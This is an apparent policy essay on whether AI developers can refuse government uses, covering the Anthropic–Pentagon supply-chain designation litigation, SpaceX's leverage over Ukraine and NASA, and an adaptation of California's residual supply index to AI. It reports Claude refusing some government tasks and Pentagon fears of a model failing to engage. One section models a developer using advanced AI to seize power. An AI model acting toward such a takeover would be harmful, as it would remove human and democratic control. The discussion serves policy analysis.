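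Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of FASCSA, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic's lack of hostile intent made no difference, because the law covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The judges pointed out that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon had been unsure whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas operation. They thought officials could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

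These examples looked weaker in the California record. The refusals Lin discussed came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed, before the designation, that the company did not object to the operation. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and it was reluctant to overrule officials on national security. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice was harmless, because notice would not have changed the decision.

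The difference between the statutes explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The government had argued in California that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was punished only after it refused to drop its restrictions. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that the threats began once the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports her reading. A future government could probably reduce its legal risk by taking the same action with less public abuse and discussing only the contract in its memorandum.

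Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant FASCSA to protect systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) agrees that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations.

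Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by that date.

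### Whether being hard to replace led to coercion

The dispute is an imperfect test of this view, because the Pentagon did not regard Anthropic as irreplaceable. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He probably underestimated how long they would need to take over. Even so, a government that thinks it can easily replace a supplier has less reason to seize control of it and more freedom to punish it.

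Anthropic became harder to replace when it released Mythos, and much of the government responded by cooperating. NASA joined the National Security Agency in deploying the model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This is only weak evidence against the view that scarcity leads to coercion. The government did not need to invoke the Defense Production Act, because Anthropic was already offering Mythos for the cyber defence work that agencies wanted. A better test would be a scarce model whose developer refused a use the government badly wanted, but no such case is public.

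The June ban on foreign users fits the view better. Officials tolerated Anthropic's control over Mythos until they disagreed with how it used that control, then intervened. But the government had a security reason, so the ban was regulation as much as capture.

### Why coercion may not get the state what it wants

A company working under compulsion may lose its best people and do only the minimum required. Anthropic seems especially vulnerable because many of its researchers joined for its principles. But the government never forced it to work, so nobody knows how many would have left. The closest evidence comes from other companies. Kalinowski left OpenAI over an agreement its leaders had signed voluntarily, and 38 employees of large AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

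Poor cooperation would do the most damage to later models. Anthropic told the court that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and that updating it means training a replacement. A government that took over today's model would hold a copy that slowly fell behind. Suppose the model is worth 6 units a month more to the state than the best model from a willing rival, and rivals close that gap evenly over six months. The copy is then worth only 18 units more in total, and the state would need willing engineers to keep the lead for longer.

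The Pentagon's arguments support this reply. It told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's moral views. Lin found no evidence for this. But a government that fears sabotage from a supplier it has paid and praised should fear it much more from a supplier it has forced to work for it.

A second reply, which the record strongly supports, is that punishing a company is different from obtaining its service. The designations removed Claude from military work, but they did not get the Pentagon a version without the exclusions or Anthropic's agreement to drop them. Anthropic had already offered the continued supply that Hegseth ordered for the transition. Lin also read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, and a company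 has no reason to give in to a threat that the government will carry out anyway.

Punishing a company can still benefit the state if it deters other suppliers. Suppose each of four other companies has a 90 per cent chance of demanding a condition that would do the state 5 units of harm, and punishing one company cuts that chance to 20 per cent. The punishment then prevents 14 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if it does the state less harm than that. With only one other company to deter, it prevents 3.5 units. Making an example of a company is therefore most useful in a market with several suppliers, where the state also needs that company least.

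The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic warned in October that the ruling put US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). But OpenAI obtained written limits within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and more than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Companies may have been deterred more from fighting the Pentagon in public than from asking it for conditions.

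Courts did make coercion harder, though less so than Lin's ruling alone would suggest. Her March order stopped the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott within a month, before either could do most of its damage. But she did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other suppliers, and the FASCSA exclusion stayed in force throughout. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that rely on Claude.

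Investors protected Anthropic more than they penalised the government. Some, including the investment firm Omidyar Network, supported a court brief in its favour, and its stock market listing in November succeeded while the FASCSA exclusion was still in force. The government cited the company's rising valuation as evidence that it had suffered no serious harm. Lin replied that the measures had been on hold for most of that time. Investors who bought shares in November knew that she had permanently blocked the boycott, so their confidence does not show how investors would treat a developer facing a full ban that no court had blocked.

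## The view that relying on a few firms trades state power for corporate power

If courts and investors protect a developer from coercion, its refusal is more likely to bind the government, which some people think would be bad. Voters can replace a president, and through him a defence secretary, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Critics therefore argue that a developer strong enough to hold the state to its terms has taken over a public decision. Besides refusing, such a company can also raise its prices, cut off a service the state has come to need, or demand something unrelated to its product.

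### Defence officials and critics of monopoly

Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that the Pentagon would not let one company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell likewise said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

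Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was disproportionate, but he accepts the principle. He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. The comparison fits Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance better than its exclusion of fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was about which missions the government should undertake at all. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about what the technology could not safely do, and an aircraft maker does tell its customers that about its aircraft.

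Congress has passed very little on the subject, which weakens Michael's appeal to it. Security Management points out that the limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Anthropic was therefore resisting Hegseth's judgment more than any decision by legislators, though Hegseth at least answers to an elected president.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a distrust of large companies. They divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a small group of entrenched firms controls the technology that applications depend on. They think this endangers democracy because companies whose models underlie most applications can influence what people read and discuss, and can use their wealth to buy political influence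 through lobbying. They think it matters little whether a firm or one person is in charge, since a firm follows its private interests and an individual may have "ideological or idiosyncratic aims". They also expect a military that buys from an oligopoly to pay high prices and get worse products.

The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept any lawful use, while Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that limit the suppliers' power over everyone, such as requiring their systems to work together, forbidding them to discriminate between customers, and creating publicly owned alternatives. These rules would also weaken refusals. A government could switch more easily between compatible systems, and no company could withdraw a public model. A ban on discrimination might still let a developer prohibit surveillance by every customer, but probably not by one agency alone.

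### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is the closest thing to a sole supplier that governments already depend on. It has a near-monopoly on US space launches and runs Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites that provides internet access almost anywhere. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, while OneWeb, its most advanced rival, had about 650.

In his best-known intervention, Musk refused in 2022 to turn on Starlink near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. The Ukrainians had not known that Starlink was already unavailable there when they asked him. In September 2023, newspapers reported, based on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, that he had switched it off to stop the attack. Within days Isaacson admitted that he had wrongly thought Musk made the decision on the night of the attack, according to Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk’s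 biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*.

According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began, but Musk says SpaceX had never activated it. He first said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later added that US sanctions forbade the service without special permission. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury to confirm this but had no reply when it published. Musk also said he would have turned Starlink on if President Biden had directed him to.

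A second episode from the same month became public only in July 2025, in a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in parts of Kherson and Donetsk during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces went dark, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town. The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear attack, a worry some senior US officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying why. A few months before the report, Musk had written that "we would never do such a thing".

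If Reuters is right, Musk affected a battle without asking either government. Ukraine had little choice but to stay on good terms with him. In November 2022 one of its ministers, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly said he trusted Starlink. In mid-2023 the Pentagon contracted to pay for Ukraine's coverage, which gave the US government a formal claim on a service that had depended partly on Musk's generosity.

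SpaceX also tried to restrict how Ukraine used Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended the service for offensive use and had taken steps to prevent such use. Ukrainian specialists have since fitted Starlink antennas to attack drones, according to Insurance Journal. SpaceX either relaxed this limit or could not enforce it, even though the company ran the network and no rival could replace it.

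### The threat to withdraw Dragon

In June 2025 Musk fell out with President Trump over a spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle able to carry crews to the International Space Station. Russia's Soyuz was the only alternative, because Boeing's Starliner had flown astronauts just once and had performed so badly that they had to return on a Dragon, according to the Associated Press' *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025).

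Musk withdrew the threat about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*, but NASA's lawyers had felt obliged to consider whether his post counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. Two days after the threat, Warren (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to the acting national security adviser to ask which other suppliers could step in. She noted that people were calling for the government to nationalise SpaceX or seize control of it under the Defense Production Act, and that another law would allow the government to use the company's patents without a licence. Using the patents would not have given the government another way to send people to the space station that summer.

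The government then checked whether it could carry out Trump's threat. On 9 June the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" showing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether viable competitors were available, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of the contracts, as Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) also reports, so by this rough test SpaceX was a pivotal supplier.

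### What the government conceded to SpaceX

SpaceX kept its contracts and won more. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded it $2.3 billion for a military communications network and $4.2 billion for satellites that track aircraft and missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America’s War Machine*. People familiar with the tracking project said the government had tailored its request closely to what SpaceX could offer.

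The government also seems to have conceded on price. During the war with Iran, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 for each Starlink connection on its attack drones but using a service worth closer to $25,000 a month. Pentagon officials objected that SpaceX had designed the higher rate for aircraft, whereas the drones used the connection for minutes or hours. The Pentagon eventually paid the increase, which almost doubled the cost of a $30,000 drone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. Musk and Parnell both said the report was wrong, but neither explained why.

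The reports do not suggest that Trump gave Musk anything on the spending bill. The government also did not accept its dependence on SpaceX as permanent. In the days after the threat, Pentagon and NASA officials pressed SpaceX's competitors to develop alternative rockets and spacecraft, according to Ynet News' *Pentagon and NASA urge SpaceX competitors to develop rockets and spacecraft*, citing the Washington Post. In August 2026, the Pentagon also gave three smaller companies contracts for aircraft tracking, Novelly (2026) reports in *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*.

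SpaceX therefore used its position mainly to protect its business and, if Reuters is right, to raise its prices. This supports the fear of corporate power, but it is weaker evidence about whether a sole supplier can stop a government from doing something it wants to do. The nearest example is from Taiwan. In 2024 Congressman Mike Gallagher wrote to Musk about concerns that SpaceX was withholding satellite service from US troops there, possibly in breach of its contracts. SpaceX disputed this. By April 2026 Reuters could not determine whether the troops had received the service, according to Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

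SpaceX and Anthropic both quarrelled with the Trump administration, and the government punished only Anthropic, which it could replace within months. That fits the view that being irreplaceable protects a company. But Musk had been Trump's adviser and financial backer, and he withdrew his threat the same day, so the government had less reason to retaliate.

### Whether a veto is different from a power to act

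Defenders of Anthropic can reply that a veto is much less dangerous than a power to act. If a company refuses to help a government monitor its citizens, the government keeps every power it had and the citizens are no worse off. The company cannot order anyone's arrest or spend public money. Democracies already let courts and second chambers block a government, partly because preventing an abuse is often safer than trying to undo it.

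This reply is persuasive in the case of Anthropic's refusal. The company announced its two exclusions in advance, and they covered only the use of its own product. It also offered to keep supplying Claude while the Pentagon found a replacement. The Pentagon remained free to hire more analysts, buy another model or ask Congress for new powers.

A refusal can still do harm. Rozenshtein notes that spies may need AI to find real threats in public data, and that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians. If he is right, a binding refusal could lead to avoidable deaths. A government that goes without the refused capability may also fall behind an adversary whose suppliers do not refuse. But these are arguments against a particular refusal, and a court that blocks a useful programme does the same kind of harm.

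The reply works best when a refusal leaves people no worse off than if the company had never supplied anything. Musk's refusal over Crimea roughly meets that standard, since Ukraine would have had no such service there without Starlink. But the Ukrainians had planned an attack believing that Starlink covered the area, so the company should have made its limits clear. The reported shutdown around Kherson does not meet that standard, because soldiers were already using the service and lost it during an operation.

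### When refusing becomes a power over others

Dependence weakens the distinction further. Suppose an asylum agency can decide 1,000 cases a week. It then buys an AI model that allows half its staff to decide 1,500, and lays off the other half. If the company had refused to sell the model, the agency would still be deciding 1,000 cases, but if the company withdraws it later, the agency can decide only 500. The company can now threaten the agency with the loss of 1,000 cases a week, although the model added only 500.

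Withdrawing the model would also hurt people with a legal right to a decision. If a company refuses to help with asylum claims, benefits, court records or emergency services, the people who depend on them are left waiting, whereas a refusal to help with surveillance mostly leaves people alone. For duties like these, an agency could keep enough staff to work without the model, or the contract could require the company to give long notice before withdrawing it.

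A company can also use its veto to bargain for something unrelated to how the government uses its product. Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for two purposes, but a company the government depended on more could offer to keep its service running if the government dropped an investigation or changed a tax law. Musk's threat to withdraw Dragon had nothing to do with how NASA used the spacecraft. He was responding to a threat to his contracts, but another owner could threaten to withdraw a service without being threatened first.

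Another problem is that a developer can refuse selectively. If it supplies enforcement tools to one party's administration and denies them to the other's, voters who elect the second party get a less capable government. Rozenshtein's example is xAI refusing to help a later president with asylum or civil rights work. A developer that refuses mass surveillance to every government treats the two main US parties alike, even if one of them wants surveillance more. Favouritism is easier to spot when a developer publishes a rule that applies to every customer. Anthropic publishes its general policy but reserves the right to agree different limits with particular governments.

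Refusals that differ by country are already common. Anthropic rules out the mass surveillance of Americans but accepts foreign intelligence work. US law makes the same distinction, but it offers little comfort to foreigners. Taiwanese officials worry about Musk's business interests in China, where Tesla has a major factory, and Taiwan is developing its own satellite network. A person familiar with the views of Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, told Reuters that Italy needed "assurances that we can't be shut down". Musk says he would obey a US president's directive, so foreign customers have to worry about the US government's wishes as well as his.

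### Whether a firm could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise the more extreme danger that a company or its leaders might use advanced AI to seize power themselves. No company has done this, so the concern rests on reasoning about what future systems might make possible. Anyone who tries to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, a small group might need far fewer willing people. A developer's leaders would be well placed to try, since they can use their best models before any customer and without the limits they impose on customers. Anthropic, for example, decided which organisations would first receive Mythos Preview.

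Having several developers helps if the others can detect a takeover attempt and have systems good enough to resist it. But each additional developer might also make an attempt. Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of trying. If there is only one developer and an attempt would succeed half the time, the overall chance of a takeover is 0.5 per cent. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one tries is about 4.9 per cent. The overall chance of a takeover then falls to about 0.25 per cent if an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but rises to about 1 per cent if it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. More developers therefore make a takeover less likely only if rivals are close enough in capability to be a real obstacle.

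A government could also use AI to seize power, and a developer's refusal would then be especially valuable. Someone who wants few developers so that their refusals constrain the state is therefore accepting more danger from companies in return for less from the state. But a developer would probably need a much larger lead over its rivals to take over a country than to hold a government to a narrow condition. A modest lead is enough to enforce such a condition if rivals insist on it too or the state finds switching expensive. A few developers with similar models, each willing to refuse the same abuses, would therefore be safer than one developer far ahead of the rest.

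### Limits set by legislatures

Rozenshtein thinks the public should not have to choose between a company's judgment and a defence secretary's, as do Sanders and Schneier. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation can create limits that outlast a change of supplier or president. He also wants Congress to require more reporting on how the military uses AI, so that the public can judge whether the limits work. Sanders and Schneier warn against relying on a "corporate hero" to stand in the government's way. They want Congress to restrict military activities that the public finds unacceptable, and to strengthen the legal protections around procurement so that the government cannot punish a company for its terms.

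A limit passed by Congress would answer much of the objection to corporate power. Michael complained that Anthropic was adding to what Congress had passed, and he could hardly say that of a limit in the law itself. Voters could also change such a limit. A company could still decline to sell for uses that Congress allowed. Rozenshtein thinks it should then lose at most the government's business, since neither side should be able to conscript the other.

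Getting Congress to act is difficult. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a "policy vacuum" in which the main constraint on military AI is the Pentagon's general guidance about human judgment. Lawfare calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract", because agencies and vendors use procurement deals to settle questions that lawmakers have left open. Members of Congress proposed new measures on military AI in 2026, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). But a president can veto a bill that forbids a use he wants, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

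Waiting may make legislation harder. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, in which lawmakers hesitate to regulate a new technology because they know too little about it, and by the time they understand it, the industry is powerful enough to resist. A market with a few very rich developers could make this worse. Those companies might support a ban on uses they already refuse but oppose laws that would limit their own power.

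*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The riskiest uses would then have to wait until Congress agreed, instead of being allowed until Congress forbids them, as is usually the case now. Congress would first have to pass the approval requirement, and a president might object to that as strongly as to a ban.

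The executive can also ignore a limit or read it so narrowly that it no longer applies. Speaking on a Lawfare podcast about OpenAI's agreement, Rozenshtein said that the company might believe Pentagon guidelines protected it while the Pentagon knew it could change them. A statute is harder to change than a guideline, but government lawyers can still interpret it narrowly, and the public may never learn how they apply it in a classified programme. Courts may not correct those interpretations either. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation suggests as much. Rozenshtein himself writes that he does not trust the Trump administration to stay within even the broad limits of existing law.

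Company refusals would therefore still be useful after Congress had acted, and easier to defend. A developer that blocked a use Congress had banned would be helping to enforce a public decision rather than imposing its own. It would need legal protection from retaliation, which Sanders and Schneier's procurement reforms might provide. The Pentagon and the company could still disagree about whether a particular programme broke the ban. Congress could keep that disagreement from becoming another contest of strength by giving a court or an independent inspector access to the classified systems and the authority to decide.

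## How to test whether an AI developer is pivotal

In 2025, the General Services Administration asked agencies whether SpaceX had viable competitors, which was a rough test of whether the company was pivotal. California's electricity grid operator had developed a more exact test two decades earlier, after market shares had failed to show which power companies could raise prices. With some changes, that test also works for AI developers.

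### Why market shares failed in California

California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let suppliers charge market prices if they passed a screen based on the HHI and a market share of no more than 20 per cent. Every supplier passed. According to *Comments Of The California Independent System Operator Corporation*, which the grid operator (CAISO) filed with the commission in October 2002, each supplier had less than 10 per cent of the market and the HHI was well below 2,000. But the cost of wholesale energy rose from $7.7 billion in 1999 to $27 billion in 2000. CAISO concluded that higher demand, more expensive gas and less hydroelectric power could not fully explain such high prices, and that suppliers had also used their market power.

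Market shares did not reveal this because demand for electricity changes by the hour and barely responds to price. When demand is close to the limit of supply, the grid needs almost every power station, so a company with a modest share can become indispensable. *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index* (Sheffrin, 2002) gives figures for the busiest hour of 2001, when demand was 45,197 megawatts and total supply was 47,155, leaving 1,958 to spare. The largest supplier had 3,683 megawatts, less than 8 per cent of the total, but the grid would have run short without it. On a quiet night, the grid could easily have done without that company, even though its share was the same.

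### The residual supply index

A supplier is pivotal if its capacity is larger than the margin by which total supply exceeds demand. CAISO began with this yes-or-no test, but found that a supplier that was almost pivotal could often raise prices too. It therefore developed the residual supply index (RSI), which measures how close a supplier is to being pivotal:

RSI = (total supply − the supplier's own capacity) ÷ demand

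A supplier with an RSI below 1 is pivotal. Suppose three suppliers have 60, 40 and 30 units of capacity, 130 in all.

| Supplier | Capacity | RSI when demand is 100 | RSI when demand is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| B | 40 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| C | 30 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

When demand is 100, A and B are both pivotal. C is not, because A and B together have exactly 100 units. When demand falls to 60, any two of them can meet it, so none is pivotal. The HHI is about 3,610 in both cases because it is calculated from their shares of capacity, which don't depend on demand.

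The RSI also measures the size of the shortage. When demand is 100 and A withdraws, the buyer can still meet 70 per cent of its needs, whereas with an RSI of 0 it could meet none of them.

The federal commission proposed a pivotal-supplier test in November 2001, but applied it only to the busiest hour of the year. CAISO wanted to look at every hour and tolerate some tight ones, because occasional high prices encourage companies to build power stations. It suggested, as a basis for discussion, that a supplier should fail if its RSI was below 110 per cent (1.1 in the table above) for more than 5 per cent of the year, or 438 hours. The extra 10 per cent allows for the possibility that several large suppliers raise their prices together without an explicit agreement. The five largest non-utility suppliers all failed on the figures for 2000, with RSIs at or below 110 per cent for 19.5 to 23.3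 per cent of the year.

When CAISO calculated how much capacity a supplier could withhold, it also excluded any capacity the supplier had already sold under long-term, fixed-price contracts. A supplier gains nothing on that capacity by driving up the market price. Similarly, a developer that has signed away its right to object to a use can no longer bargain by refusing that use.

### What the California data showed

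Prices in California were furthest above the competitive level when the RSI was low. CAISO compared three summers, using the RSI of the largest supplier in each hour and an estimate of competitive prices.

| June to September | Hours with RSI below 1.1 | Hours with RSI below 1.0 | Average price above the competitive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 19% | 67% |
| 2001 | 33% | 3% | 14% |
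| 2002 | about 10% | 2% | 4% (preliminary) |

The pattern also held from hour to hour. In the peak hours of summer 2000, prices averaged close to the competitive level when the RSI was about 1.2, and about double that level when the RSI was 1.0. At the same RSI, prices were further above cost when total demand was higher.

This is good evidence that the RSI was more useful than market shares in California, though CAISO was arguing for its own index. The three summers also differed in other ways. In June 2001 the federal commission imposed price caps across the western states, Californians cut their consumption, and much of the state's generating capacity came under long-term contracts. The caps would have lowered prices whatever the RSI was. That may be why prices fell so much further between 2000 and 2001 than the share of hours with an RSI below 1.1 did.

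The data also concern prices. Nobody has tested whether a low RSI lets a supplier impose conditions on how a buyer uses its product, so the 110 per cent threshold has no special meaning for refusals.

### Removing several suppliers at once

A buyer that can meet its needs after losing any one supplier may still fall short if two or three withdraw together. In the example above, when demand is 60, losing both A and B leaves 30 units, for an RSI of 0.5. A and B are then jointly pivotal, although neither is pivotal alone.

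CAISO uses a version of the test that removes the three largest suppliers, mainly for parts of the grid where the power lines are full and only a few companies can supply the area. If the remaining suppliers cannot meet demand, CAISO treats the area as uncompetitive and can replace a supplier's high bid with an estimate of its costs.

The number three is a practical choice. In 2012 the federal commission asked CAISO's advisory committee whether three was the right number. Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, concede that theory gives no strong reason to prefer three to two. But they point out that the test counts every remaining power station as an alternative, including those too expensive to keep prices down. It therefore overstates competition, and removing a third supplier helps correct for this. The test can also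 err in the other direction, because CAISO may underestimate a plant's costs and cut a reasonable bid.

The test's result can depend heavily on how many suppliers are removed. When CAISO (2019) applied the test to the whole Californian market for 2018, it found 55 uncompetitive hours with three suppliers removed and 20 with two removed.

### Adapting the test to AI developers

The same calculation can be set up for an AI developer in five steps:

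1. Fix the use, the lowest capability the state would accept for it (the bar), and the date by which the state needs the model.
2. List the developers whose models clear the bar, that the state may lawfully buy from, and that would sell for this use. Include the refuser for now.
3. Add up the computing capacity they could provide for the use by that date.
4. Remove the refuser.
5. Divide what is left by the capacity the use requires.

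If a developer excludes one use but allows the rest, only the excluded use counts as demand. Suppose a ministry needs 100 units of computing capacity, including 20 for surveillance, and suppliers A, B and C have the capacities given earlier. If A refuses to supply anything, its RSI is 0.7 and it is pivotal. If A excludes only surveillance, the ministry can use B and C for surveillance and A for other work. B and C together have 70 units for a use that needs 20, so A's RSI is 3.5. A developer is therefore less likely to be pivotal for a single use than for everything the state does, unless that use needs an exceptionally good model.

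Whether a developer is pivotal depends just as much on the date. For a classified task due in the last week of February 2026, Anthropic's RSI was 0, because no other model was yet integrated into the US military's classified systems. By September the Pentagon had moved most of that work to other models, so Anthropic was no longer pivotal for most of it.

The bar a rival's model must clear is harder to determine, but it follows from the state's choice between accepting the refuser's condition and switching to the rival. The bar equals the value of the refuser's model to the state, minus the value the state loses by accepting the condition, plus the switching cost. A broader condition lowers the bar, so more rivals clear it and the refuser is less likely to be pivotal.

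Setting the bar this way also avoids the fault that Bushnell and colleagues found in the electricity test. A willing developer whose model is too weak for the task is like a power station that is too expensive to run. Counting either as supply overstates the buyer's real alternatives.

Capacity usually matters less for AI than for electricity, because a developer can copy a model. A power company that wants to replace a rival's output may have to build another plant, which takes years. A developer with a good enough model can run more copies on suitable rented chips or the state's own hardware. Suppose a use needs 1,000 chips. If one willing developer has a good enough model and can get 50,000 chips, the refuser's RSI is 50; if no willing developer has such a model, it is 0. The RSI therefore depends mainly on whether at least one willing developer has a good enough model, and values close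 to 1 should be rare.

They can still occur when chips are scarce. A developer may have plenty of capacity in its commercial data centres but very little in those cleared for secret work. If it can find only 600 of the 1,000 chips in time, the refuser's RSI is 0.6. The state could then use what it has for the most urgent work. Some White House officials feared such a shortage when they opposed wider access to Mythos.

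An open-weight model that the state has already downloaded is supply that nobody can withdraw. If the model is capable enough for a given use and the state has enough hardware to run it, no developer is pivotal for that use, and even a refusal by all of them would not prevent it.

### A trial on a capability index

One can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to see how the number of suppliers depends on the level of capability required. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests of AI models into this single scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On 24 April 2026, the leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Qwen3.5-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 155 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

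The table below is only an illustration. It assumes that the US military would not buy from Alibaba, that the three American companies have enough computing capacity, and that each would sell unless it is the one refusing.

| Bar | Developers that clear it | Of these, open to the US military | Pivotal developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | None |
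| 157 | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI, Google | None |
| 158 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Raising the bar from 155 to 158 cuts the number of suppliers from four to one. Anthropic is not pivotal at any of these bars, because OpenAI always remains. OpenAI is pivotal only at 158, where it is the sole supplier.

A lower bar would include open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January 2026. If that gap held in April, an open-weight model would have scored about 150, and at that bar no refusal would have left the state without a supplier. However, many popular open-weight models are Chinese. Akimitsu reports that such models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. A military that ruled out Chinese models might have to use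 a weaker one.

These counts are quite uncertain. Only Claude's score had been confirmed when the ranking appeared. The ranking listed just four models, so xAI or another developer may also have cleared the lower bars. The differences between the scores are also within the margin of error. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 155 to 161, which includes the scores of both Gemini and Claude. A claim that OpenAI alone cleared a bar of 158 in April could therefore easily be wrong.

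The scores also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points represent less than three months of progress.

A more basic problem is that the index measures general ability, while a state wants to know whether a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI describes a score on its own as an abstract number. Anthropic came third in the April ranking with Claude Opus 4.7, but Mythos Preview may well have made it pivotal for finding software flaws, at least for a while. A serious test would have to compare the models on the state's own tasks, using the versions and networks the state would use.

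### What published HHI figures measure

The HHIs researchers have calculated for AI range from very low to very high, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Dividing 10,000 by an HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms or countries that would produce it.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer (Akimitsu) | about 490 | 20 |
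| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026, by provider (Akimitsu) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Market for model services, early 2026, by company (Du) | 2,086 | 5 |
| Frontier models released from January to July 2026, by country (Akimitsu) | 5,539 | 2 |

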